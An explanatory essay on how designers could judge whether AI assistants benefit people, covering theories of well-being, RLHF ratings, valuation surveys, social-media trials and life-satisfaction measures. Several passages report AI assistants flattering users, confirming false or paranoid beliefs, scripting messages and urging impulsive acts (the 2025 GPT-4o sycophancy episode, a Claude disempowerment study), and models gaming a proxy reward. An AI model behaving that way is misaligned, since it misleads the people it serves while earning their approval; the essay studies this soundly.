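# How to Know What Benefits People, Now and in the Distant Future, When Designing AI

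## What "benefit" means and what would have to be known

Companies that build artificial intelligence, and the governments that regulate them, say they want it to benefit people. Whether a given system does so depends partly on what makes a life go well, which is a question for philosophers. It also depends on how to measure people's wellbeing and how to decide between people whose interests conflict, which economists, psychologists and political theorists have long tried to work out. Benefit to people who will live a century from now is even harder to judge, because nobody can ask them anything. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay in The Gradient by writers from the AI field, acknowledges that "beneficial AI" is an easy phrase to use but hard to define in practice.

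### A warmer assistant

A general-purpose assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language, and its makers have to decide how it talks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training such systems, compares two possible answers to someone who is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. The blunt one tells the person that they'll be fine and should practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one first acknowledges that the situation is stressful, then suggests a single practice run, one or two points to get across, and rest. The advice is much the same, but which tone should the assistant use?

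OpenAI has had to answer this in public. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained that the new model was less friendly than its predecessor, GPT-4o. The Independent reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised a warmer personality that would still be less annoying "to most users" than GPT-4o's. That November, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced a warmer default model and eight preset styles, including Friendly, Efficient and Cynical. By May 2026 the default model was also drawing on past chats, uploaded files and, for users who connected it, Gmail. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) pointed out that not everyone wants a chatbot that remembers things.

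Anyone who wants to say whether the warmer design benefits people has four things to find out.

What is good for a person might be comfort, getting what they ask for, or having real friends, and a person can have one of these without the others.

Benefit to the user counts, and so, presumably, does benefit to the user's friends, who may hear from the user less or find the user easier company. Others to consider are people who never use the product, children who will grow up with it, and people not yet born who will inherit whatever habits it creates.

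Designers need to know how to weigh gains against losses. Suppose an AI's warmth slightly cheers 900,000 users out of a million and makes 1,000 of them badly dependent. A designer could know exactly what each user gains or loses and still not know whether the trade is good.

The figures in the last paragraph are invented, so we would still have to find out what the decision will cause. A warm answer might give a shy person the courage to call a friend, or it might replace the call. Which of these happens is a factual question, and researchers have begun to study it in controlled trials, including one with AI built to seek a relationship with its user. The effects after thirty years are harder to determine.

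People can easily treat evidence about one of these unknowns as if it settled another. A poll in which most users like the warm version gives a designer some evidence about what users want, but none about the friends and not much about the thousand.

### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry distinguishes this from moral value with the example of a donation to charity, which may be morally good and good for the people it helps without necessarily being good for the donor. The theories below concern what is good for someone in itself, as opposed to things like money and sleep, which matter mostly for what they bring.

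Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. In the simplest version, Jeremy Bentham's, a pleasure counts for more the longer and more intense it is. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. The most serious objection comes from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of their lives. They would never notice the machine. If pleasure is all that matters, a person should plug in. Nozick thought this would be a bad mistake, because people want to do things as well as experience doing them. Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure when they forget about pleasure and care about real activities, so a hedonist would expect them to recoil from the machine even if hedonism were true. The Stanford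 Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as unresolved and warns against dismissing hedonism after only a quick look at the thought experiment.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Economists came to favour this view because pleasures are private and hard to compare, whereas choices are observable and seem to show what people prefer.

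Deciding which desires to count is difficult. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a drug that gives no pleasure but makes whoever takes it wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes very painful if it isn't satisfied within an hour, but the supply never runs out. A theory that adds up satisfied desires according to their strength implies that the drug improves the addict's life, because the addict now satisfies one very strong desire every day for ever. Few people would believe that. Parfit shows that the theory can't be repaired by ignoring every desire that the person would rather not have. Someone in agony has a strong desire to be out of that state and would rather not have that desire either, so ignoring it would imply that agony is not bad for them. He finds it more plausible to count only "global" desires,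 which concern a whole life or a large part of one, such as the addict's desire to be rid of the drug.

Global desires can be strange too. John Rawls imagined a person who could make great progress in mathematics and who, knowing this, prefers to spend life counting blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be the best life for that person. Another objection to desire theories is probably the strongest, because changing which desires count can't answer it. People mostly want things because they think those things are good. Someone wants to write a fine novel, for example, because it seems worth doing. If that is right, desire theorists reverse the explanation when they say that things are good for people because people want them.

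Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty, and other lists add friendship. Parfit counts deception, manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity as bad. Critics call such theories élitist. A theorist who lists knowledge, for example, has to say that study would be good even for a woman who dislikes it and wants no part of it.

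List theorists have two decent replies. The first is to count a listed good only when the person also enjoys it or wants it. Parfit ends with a similar proposal, that knowledge or love without any pleasure may be worth nothing to a person, and so may pleasure in the wrong things, while the two together make a life good. The second is that having a theory of what is good for people doesn't entitle anyone to impose it on them. A list theorist can put autonomy on the list and oppose all paternalism as firmly as any liberal. It remains hard to say who should write the list and from what evidence. The list ultimately rests on reflective judgement, but so does the case for hedonism or a desire theory.

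Suppose a man has moved to a new city where he knows hardly anyone, and he spends an enjoyable hour most evenings talking to a warm chatbot. A simple hedonist counts the hour as good for him, as long as it doesn't deprive him of more pleasure elsewhere, and doesn't object to the friendship being one-sided in itself. A desire theorist who adds up desires agrees, since each evening the man wants the conversation and gets it. That theorist has to agree even if the product created the desire, which is uncomfortably close to the drug case. But if asked what sort of life he wants, the man may talk about the people he hoped to meet. On the global version of the theory, the evenings may then do little for him. A list theorist would ask whether an hour with a program contains any friendship at all.

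The disagreement is sharper if he falsely believes that something at the other end cares about him. Parfit discusses a person whom others deceive and who never finds out. If only experience matters, the deception is not bad for that person. If success in getting what he wants in his own life matters, it is bad for him, provided he wants nobody to deceive him. A list theorist thinks it is bad for him whether or not he wants to avoid it, and that if he does want to avoid it, this is because it is bad for him.

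If a year of such evenings leaves the man lonelier, with fewer friends and wishing he had spent the time differently, none of the theorists above would defend the design. The Gradient essay relies on this kind of agreement. It acknowledges that there is no consensus on what well-being is, and lists things that most accounts would count as good: close relationships, meaningful work, a sense of growth, and good feelings. The list gives designers some guidance, but it helps least when people enjoy a product and ask for more of it while some good on the list may be declining unnoticed. The warm assistant could be such a product.

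### Preferences, values and interests

Preferences, values, interests and well-being are different things. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, whether a person states it or shows it by choosing. A value is a lasting standard that a person uses to judge options and their own preferences. A person has an interest in whatever would make their life go better, whether or not they know about it. Well-being is how well a person's life goes for them.

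At one in the morning the man prefers to keep talking, though sleep is in his interest. He also values keeping up with old friends, and by that standard he may disapprove of his own preference. A person's values can also conflict with their well-being, as when someone gives up a comfortable life for a cause. So a system could satisfy all his preferences but go against his values, or serve his values in a way that leaves him worse off.

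Work on AI often treats these as the same thing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this approach "preferentist" and describes its simplest form as the view that an AI system is aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes developers who train on ratings for replacing values with preferences, on the assumption that preferences adequately represent values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a preference as only an ordering, which doesn't record why the person holds it. If two people both pick the warm answer about the presentation, one because it is better advice and the other because it is flattering, the data are identical.

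Economists and philosophers have proposed repairs for this problem. They leave out choices that people make under addiction, correct preferences for known biases, or ask people which preferences they would prefer to have. *Full-Stack Alignment* replies that every such repair uses a standard from outside the preferences to decide which of them should count. That seems right. Leaving out an addict's choices, for example, requires a standard other than the addict's own preferences. This is less clearly a reason to give up on preferences, since developers can at least collect them.

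### How developers train assistants on ratings

Developers use the data they collect for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that most shapes an assistant's manner. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's early version. The researchers started with a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next word. First, people wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Next, the model produced several answers to the same request, people ranked them, and the researchers trained a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to answers that people would rank higher. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them without a human needing to read them, and an algorithm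 adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The score has a definite meaning. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, if two answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The scores predict which text a rater will pick. Equal scores mean either text is equally likely to be picked, and a two-point lead means the higher-scoring text has about an 88% chance. The scores don't estimate what the text does for anyone afterwards. They also combine the preferences of raters who disagree, in effect by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

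Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have fitted a model to the preferences of a particular group for a particular use. They hired about 40 contractors, mostly English-speaking and living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions. The requests came largely from OpenAI's business customers, who, the researchers note, might want to keep people on a platform longer than those people would want. The contractors couldn't see where an answer would end up.

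Developers have since added other methods, and Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. But RLHF still largely determines tone, and he calls its reward signal "at best a proxy objective". A model trained too hard on that proxy learns to score well without getting better.

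### Why declining to choose is also a choice

Philosophers have argued about well-being since Plato, and a software company won't settle the question, but a designer can't easily avoid it because training needs a target. Even a model that hasn't been trained on ratings has been trained to predict the next word. Lambert gives such a model the opening of a sentence about the American president in 2006, and it supplies the name and then continues with loosely related internet text. This output is no more neutral than a polite answer, and it is much less useful.

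In practice, a developer who sets well-being aside relies on what is easy to measure. Time on a site is easier to record than the health of someone's relationships, so it guides design more. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an example. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o with, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small test appeared to like it. The model then flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive acts, and the company began to withdraw it three days after the release. OpenAI suspects that several changes acted together, so the ratings were probably not the only cause. The company's written rules for the model discouraged flattery, but the rewards it set in training encouraged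 it.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes better targets. The company says it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and expects the people ChatGPT helps to subscribe. These are sensible things to consider, but each still measures use or approval, and Parfit's addict would also return every day and renew the subscription.

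The designer could let users choose for themselves, as the preset styles partly do. A serious argument for this is that people are entitled to run their own lives, even badly. But someone still has to decide which styles to offer and which one is the default for people who never open the settings. Deferring to users' choices also takes a position on what people are owed, and a designer who does so should be able to defend it.

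The designer needs several kinds of evidence, which differ in what they measure and how far ahead they reach. Choices, spending and approval ratings come first, because companies already have them. Surveys and indexes of people's lives measure how users are doing beyond their use of the product. Controlled trials can show what a design causes, at least for living people over the length of the trial. Deciding who counts and how to weigh them requires rules for combining the interests of people who disagree, and attempts to ask the public directly. The next questions are about people who do not exist yet: what they might value, who could speak for them and how much weight they should get. Historical studies of effects that lasted for decades give some idea of how far a decision can reach. Beyond that range, the designer needs methods for deciding when nobody can foresee the effects.

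## What choices, spending and approval ratings show

A company that runs an assistant already knows who comes back, who pays and which answers get a thumbs-up. Economists have an argument, called revealed preference, for treating such records as evidence of benefit. For the man who has moved to a new city, the argument's premises are that he knows better than anyone else what makes his evening go well, and that he picks whatever he thinks will be best for him. If he opens the chatbot when he could have phoned an old friend or watched a film, it follows that the chatbot does him more good than either would have done. If he would turn down $5 to leave it closed for the night, it does him at least $5 more good.

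Judging the program's benefit to him by his choices puts his own judgement above a stranger's, and people tend to take more care over what they do than over what they tell a pollster. But his choices show what benefits him only under certain conditions. He has to be well informed, and he isn't if he believes the program cares about him. He needs the self-control to do what he judges best, even at one in the morning. His preferences have to be stable. If a year of use changes what he wants, he may rank the program differently at the end than at the start, and his choices alone can't show which ranking to trust. Finally, neither his use nor other people's can have side effects on those who had no say in it, such as the old friend who no longer hears from him.

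### Pricing a free service

Spending is the most familiar kind of choice data. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the goods and services that a country produces in a year, valued at their prices. In *What is generative AI worth?*, a page from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, Nguyen points out that GDP leaves out unpaid care for children and the elderly, and that an accident can raise it because repairs cost money. Free services cause a similar problem. If someone pays $20 a month for an AI assistant, they presumably value it at $20 or more, and GDP records the $20. If they use the free version, GDP records next to nothing, however much it helps them.

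Economists measure that help with consumer surplus, the most a person would pay for something minus what they actually pay. A subscriber who would pay up to $50 for the $20 assistant has a surplus of $30. But shops never find out anyone's maximum. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) proposed asking large numbers of people online about their willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which they would give something up. The subscriber who gives up the assistant also saves the $20 fee, so the smallest payment they should accept is $30, the same as their surplus.

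Collis made an early estimate of AI's value to American users by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 per user per month over twelve months, which gives about $97 billion for 2024. He and Brynjolfsson compared this with roughly $7 billion in American revenue from the generative AI of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Their comparison appeared in a Wall Street Journal article, which Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) reproduces in part.

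The fullest account of the method is more recent. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026. They asked each person a single question: would you give up all AI tools for one month, starting tomorrow morning, in exchange for a certain sum? They drew the sum at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Nobody's exact price comes out of this, but the share of people who refuse each amount traces a demand curve. The researchers fitted the chance that a person accepts an offer of *p* dollars as

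$$P(p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta \ln p)}}$$

where α and β take whatever values best match the answers. The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, up to the highest offer:

$$\text{mean} = \int_0^{500} \left[1 - P(p)\right] dp$$

The mean value per user was $124.50 a month, and the median was about $11. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. According to Nguyen, the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March and the growth came from new users.

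The mean, and therefore the national total, depends heavily on the $500 cap. About 12% of respondents refused even $500, and counting each of them at exactly $500 contributes $60 of the $124.50 mean. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the cap conservative, which is fair, since some of those people would want more. But the published median and mean imply a β of about 0.4, and for any β below 1 the mean grows without limit as the cap rises. Extending the same curve to $1,000 would give a mean of about $200 and a national total near $280 billion. The median is less sensitive to the cap and much lower, implying that half of AI users would give up every AI tool for a month for about $11.

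The offers in the AI survey were also hypothetical, so nobody stood to lose a chatbot. By contrast, Brynjolfsson (2025) describes the experiments that launched the method as "incentive compatible", meaning that participants had something real at stake and therefore a reason to answer truthfully. The survey's researchers acknowledge this limitation, but argue that any resulting bias probably affects every wave, which would make the trend more reliable than the level. They also say they leave out side effects, such as addiction and the loss or gain of expertise.

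A more basic limitation for designers is that the survey question is about losing all AI at once, so the answers can't show whether a warm assistant is better for people than a blunt one. Valuations also didn't differ detectably between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The survey does support the conclusion that a minority of people, mostly frequent users, would be very unwilling to go without these tools, and that GDP leaves out nearly all of whatever they gain.

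### Paying people to leave Facebook

Researchers can test a valuation by taking the product away and seeing how people fare without it. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial that paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the average price of a month away was $180.

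A month without Facebook improved people's subjective well-being, meaning their own reports of how they felt and how their lives were going. If that price measured benefit, the month should have left them noticeably worse off. They spent less time online and more time with family and friends, though also more time watching television alone. They went on using Facebook less after the trial ended, and they put a lower price on it.

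Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus. The natural explanation is that people couldn't easily tell what a month without Facebook would be like until they had one. But their valuations fell by only $14 to $18, about a tenth of the starting price. Even after a month that seemed to do them good, people would still have wanted a lot of money to repeat it.

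Participants may have kept valuing Facebook out of habit, even after feeling better without it. They may also want things from Facebook other than feeling well. They said they had missed it, and those who left knew less about the news at the end of the month. A hedonist would go by the well-being reports. A desire theorist could go by the price, because someone may reasonably accept a slightly worse mood in return for staying informed and in touch. The trial doesn't show which of them is right, but it does show that a price and a report of well-being can point in opposite directions for the same people in the same month. The AI valuations could conflict with well-being in the same way, which is one reason a 2026 trial in which people stopped using AI matters.

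### Products that users would rather nobody had

Both the Facebook trial and the AI survey measure what leaving is worth to one person while everyone else stays. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) argue that this is the wrong comparison when other people's use makes life worse for those who abstain.

Write *u*(1, *X*) for what a product is worth to a person who uses it when a share *X* of other people use it too, and *u*(0, *X*) for how the same person fares without it. Set the case where nobody uses it at zero. For a user who pays price *p*, the standard measure is

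$$\text{individual surplus} = u(1, X) - p - u(0, X)$$

while the benefit from the product existing at all is

$$\text{product market surplus} = u(1, X) - p$$

The payment a person demands to give up a product equals its benefit to her only if going without it while others use it leaves her as well off as if it didn't exist. Suppose a free app makes a student's month $10 worse, but being the only one of her friends without it would make the month $50 worse. She would demand $40 to delete her account, and an economist using the standard measure would record a $40 benefit. But she would also pay $10 for the app to disappear. The measure records a harm as a benefit even though she is fully informed and has perfect self-control.

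To find out whether this happens, the researchers asked American college students in the summer of 2023 to put prices on three arrangements, each lasting four weeks. The averages for active users were as follows.

| Arrangement | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The student deactivates and the others stay | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| The student deactivates after the researchers have asked all the other participants at the university to do so | wants $39 | wants $37 |
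| All participants at the university deactivate, including the student | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Among TikTok users, 60% would pay to have everyone off the platform, including themselves. For Instagram the share was 46%, and the median user would want to be paid $10 for this, so the Instagram result is weaker than the average suggests. When the researchers asked people why they kept using a platform they would rather do without, the most common reason was fear of missing out. The researchers also ran the experiment on navigation apps, where one person's use does little harm to others. Students still placed a large positive value on those apps existing, which makes it unlikely that they were just expressing a dislike of technology companies.

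There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to everyone. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users whom the researchers approached agreed to take part, and those who declined probably like the platforms more. The mass deactivation never took place, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of a university's students. Students in the Instagram experiment thought, on average, that there was about a 45% chance of reaching that share, and the researchers concede that their wording came close to deception. When asked a simpler question, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform, which reverses the order of the two platforms. The existence of a trap seems well supported, at least among these students, but its size is much less certain.

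AI could plausibly create traps of this kind. Suppose an applicant uses a chatbot to polish her cover letters because every other applicant does. She might refuse $200 to give it up alone and still prefer that nobody had it. In the AI survey, nearly half of users used the tools for work, and work use was associated with a median valuation about $9 a month higher. That might be because the tools help people do their jobs, or because people would be at a disadvantage without them when colleagues have them. But the most common use by far was looking for information, which seems more like using a map than keeping up with friends on Instagram. The $172 billion estimate doesn't separate the tools' usefulness from the disadvantage of being without them when others have them. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask AI users what they would pay, or want to receive, for everyone around them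 to lose access at the same time.

### What a thumbs-up measures

Developers rely more on ratings than on prices when they train an assistant. A rating is also a choice, since the user picks a thumbs-up over a thumbs-down, or one answer over another. But users spend nothing to give a rating, and they usually give it before they have acted on the advice.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, compared ratings with signs of harm in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They define an assistant as disempowering a person to the extent that it leads them to false beliefs about the world, value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or actions that go against their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a user's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, an assistant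 might confirm a user's belief that relatives and intelligence agencies are stalking them, pronounce a partner "toxic" and tell the user to leave, or write a romantic message that the user sends word for word.

The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for distorted beliefs. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was less common, though both rates were still above one in 10,000. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential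 for distorted beliefs.

The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Where the transcript contained signs that the harm had already happened, users who had acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message the assistant scripted gave ratings well below average, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave ratings above average.

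The low ratings are less informative than they seem, because the classifier often recognised these cases by the user's expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who express regret tend to give a thumbs-down. The high ratings from users with false beliefs matter more, because revealed preference requires people to be well informed, and these users approved of the conversations that had misinformed them. A developer who looked only at ratings would count those conversations as successes.

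It is hard to judge how far this extends. The data cover one company's product, and people who rate conversations may be unusual. Users rated whole conversations, so the ratings don't show which answer earned the thumbs-up. Most importantly, the data don't show how the same person would have rated a different assistant that evening. They might have given an even higher rating to one that gently questioned the story about the intelligence agencies. Trials that randomly assign people to sycophantic or plainer AI can supply that comparison.

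The users may also have known what they were doing. Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since patients defer to doctors every day. Someone who hates writing difficult messages and gladly hands the job over may be acting on their own values. This is a fair defence of many conversations about what to say or do, but not of the false beliefs, because hardly anyone wants to be wrong about whether their family is plotting against them.

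Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't directly determine how a finished assistant behaves, so the researchers also tested a step closer to training. They wrote 360 prompts that invite a disempowering answer, had a Claude model produce 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to choose among them. A preference model does the same job as the reward model in RLHF, and the developers had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. That is better than the user ratings alone would suggest, but it also means that the training signal did little to correct the problem. The prompts were artificial, and the model used to judge whether answers were disempowering sometimes classified near-identical ones differently.

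The researchers suggest training on longer-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction, and having assistants check in with users periodically. A rating given a month later would probably reveal a message the user regrets, but it would do less for people with false beliefs. Some users in the December sample had ended relationships or lost money because of a belief the assistant had confirmed, and most of them still held that belief.

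## What surveys and indexes of people's lives show

A thumbs-up rates a conversation, even when the user gives it a month later. Social scientists have spent decades asking people about their lives as a whole, usually without mentioning any product. If people who use an AI assistant come to report better or worse lives than similar people who don't, designers learn something they couldn't learn from ratings or prices.

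### What the surveys ask

Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people how satisfied they are with their life nowadays, on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers call the answer life satisfaction. The office also asks how worthwhile people feel the things they do are, a simple measure of purpose, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. Researchers measure mood as it happens with experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people at random moments to record what they are doing and how they feel. The researchers then average each person's reports over several days.

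Each measure suits a different theory of well-being. A hedonist would want the mood reports. Life satisfaction is closer to Parfit's global desires, because people judge their whole life by their own standards. A list theorist would want the answer about purpose, among other things. The man who has moved to a new city might report a cheerful mood whenever his phone prompts him while he is using the chatbot, but still rate his life a 5 because he expected to have friends by now. A designer who surveyed only mood would conclude that the product was working.

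The numbers people give when rating their feelings predict what they do later, even though there is no objective gauge to check them against. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) analysed about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in three countries over four decades. The lower the number people gave, the more likely they were to later leave their partner, job or neighbourhood, or to go into hospital. A single number about feelings predicted these outcomes better than a set of economic and social facts about the person.

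Mood also predicts health. In a 2011 study, Steptoe and Wardle collected mood reports from about 3,800 older people in England over one day, then counted deaths over five years. About 7% of the least happy third died, compared with under 4% of the happiest third. A later study of some 700,000 British women found no such link once the researchers allowed for the women's initial health, so happiness may not prolong life. Even so, if illness makes people unhappy and they say so, their answers still carry information about how they are doing.

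### The WELLBY

Governments want to compare effects on life satisfaction with costs. OECD's *The WELLBY Well‑being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* describes the unit that British officials use. One WELLBY is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year. If an assistant raised the life satisfaction of a million users by 0.1 points for a year, it would produce

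$$0.1 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 1 = 100{,}000 \text{ WELLBYs}$$

The Treasury recommends valuing a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, the midpoint of a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The assistant's benefit would then be worth £1.3 billion, with a range from £1 billion to £1.6 billion.

The Treasury published its guidance on the method in 2021. In June 2026, an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update it, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). She replied that a new edition of the Green Book, the government's manual for assessing spending, had reaffirmed the importance of well-being, but she didn't announce new guidance or a new figure. That edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom, so an official who followed it strictly would leave out most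 users of a global chatbot.

Estimating the 0.1 is harder than doing the multiplication. The OECD makes a reasonably robust estimate of cause and effect the first step of the method. Life satisfaction answers typically have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so researchers would need roughly 6,300 people with the assistant and 6,300 without it for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point difference. Detecting a 0.01-point difference would require a hundred times as many.

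Effects too small for any ordinary survey to detect can still decide which design scores higher. Suppose a warm assistant slightly cheers 900,000 users and makes 1,000 badly dependent. If each cheered user gains 0.01 points for a year, the gains total 9,000 WELLBYs. If each dependent user loses 3 points for a year, the losses total 3,000. The gains would exceed the losses unless each dependent user lost at least 9 points, which is nearly the whole length of the scale. Whether such small gains should outweigh such large losses depends on how we should combine gains and losses across people.

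### Whether a 7 means the same thing to everyone

Adding up WELLBYs requires every step on the scale to be the same size. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that researchers are not entitled to assume this. Suppose everyone in one town answers 7, while in another town half the people answer 5 and half answer 8. The first town has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. But the answers establish only an order. If an 8 stands for a state worth 10, a 7 for one worth 6 and a 5 for one worth 5, the first town's true average is 6 and the second's is 7.5. Stretching the scale this way keeps the answers in the same order but reverses the ranking of the towns. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known findings about happiness and concluded that all of them could be reversed in this way.

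Kaiser and Oswald's results are the best reply. The chance that people leave a job or a partner falls fairly steadily with each step up the scale. If the step from 7 to 8 were four times the size of the step from 6 to 7, we would expect that chance to fall much more sharply there, and it doesn't. The reply isn't conclusive, because the chance of leaving a job may not be proportional to how bad the job feels. But it makes extreme stretches of the scale look unlikely, and critics' arguments often depend on those.

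People may also use the same scale differently. One person might never give a 10, while another gives 10s freely. For *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked roughly 3,350 online participants questions designed to have the same answer for everyone, so that any differences would come from how people use the scale. The differences were substantial and varied with characteristics such as age. Correcting for them changed some standard findings but not others.

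Designers can partly correct for differences in how people use rating scales by comparing each person's answers before and after trying an assistant. Someone who is reluctant to give high ratings will probably be reluctant both times, so comparing the two answers cancels out the habit. The comparison fails if the person starts using the scale differently in between.

### Getting used to things

People adapt to many changes in their lives. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, followed Germans through major life events. After a marriage or a bereavement, life satisfaction mostly returned to about its earlier level, usually within a few years, but men who stayed unemployed hardly adapted.

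The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen regards this as a reason not to rely on such reports. He argues that people who have been poor or dominated all their lives often make life bearable by wanting only what seems possible, and they may say they are content. A government that went by their answers would see no reason to help them. The usual reply is that adaptation is far from complete. In the World Happiness Report of 2025, people in Finland rated their lives at 7.7 on average and people in Afghanistan at 1.4, so hardship clearly affects the answers. That reply is more convincing for hunger and war than for losses that people may never notice. For example, a child who grows up confiding in a chatbot, with no close friends to compare it with, may sincerely rate her life an 8.

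A hedonist would say that someone who has adapted and feels fine is fine, and that adapting made her better off. But a hedonist can't so easily dismiss the possibility that people's feelings change while their answers don't. As life improves, people may raise their standard for what deserves a 10. Real income per head in the United States has more than doubled since the early 1970s, while average reported happiness has barely moved. Many economists concluded that growth had stopped making Americans happier. Prati and Senik offer another explanation in *Is it possible to raise national happiness?*, which compares how people rated their lives at the time with how people later remembered the past. The remembered lives were worse than the ratings given at the time, as one would expect if people's standard for a 10 had risen. After correcting for this, they estimate that American well-being rose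 substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. Memory is weak evidence for this, since people who believe in progress may remember the past as worse than it was. But flat happiness ratings alone don't establish that well-being failed to improve.

The problem becomes severe over a century. The British average is about 7.5 out of 10, so no future improvement could raise it by more than 2.5 points. Suppose life improves as much by 2126 as it has since 1826. The average might still be 7.5 if people then reserve 10 for the best life they can imagine. A gradual decline in friendships could also leave the average unchanged, if each generation judged its friendships by those it grew up with. Life satisfaction is a useful measure, with known faults, for comparisons across a year or two, but it isn't clear that the same number refers to the same thing across generations.

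### Capabilities and composite indexes

Sen's alternative is the capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, taking part in public life or having friends. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could have eaten. The approach would judge the man in the new city by whether he could spend an evening with friends if he wanted to. A warm chatbot might improve his capabilities by giving him the confidence to join a club, or reduce them by letting his social skills decline, but he might be equally satisfied either way.

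Capabilities are hard to observe because surveys can record what people did more easily than what they could have done. Sen also declined to draw up a fixed list of capabilities because he thought each society should debate its own. In practice, statisticians collect indicators of achievements that most people would want, then decide how to combine them.

The UN's Human Development Index, which Sen helped to create, covers health, education and income. Its compilers convert each to a score between 0 and 1 and take the geometric mean:

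$$\text{HDI} = \left(I_{\text{health}} \times I_{\text{education}} \times I_{\text{income}}\right)^{1/3}$$

Until 2010, the Human Development Index was the ordinary average of its three component scores. It now uses the geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores. Suppose one country scores 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50, while another scores 0.70 on all three. The first country ranks higher under the ordinary average, with 0.72 against 0.70, but lower under the geometric mean, with 0.69 against 0.70. The ranking changes even though nobody's life has changed and both formulas nominally give the three components equal weight.

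The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, does not combine the measures in its well-being framework into an official total score. It reports on eleven aspects of life now, including housing, work-life balance and social connections, and lets visitors to its website choose how much each one counts. It separately tracks the natural, human, social and economic resources that will be available later. This makes it one of the few frameworks here that cover future people, although it measures only what they will inherit, not how well they will live.

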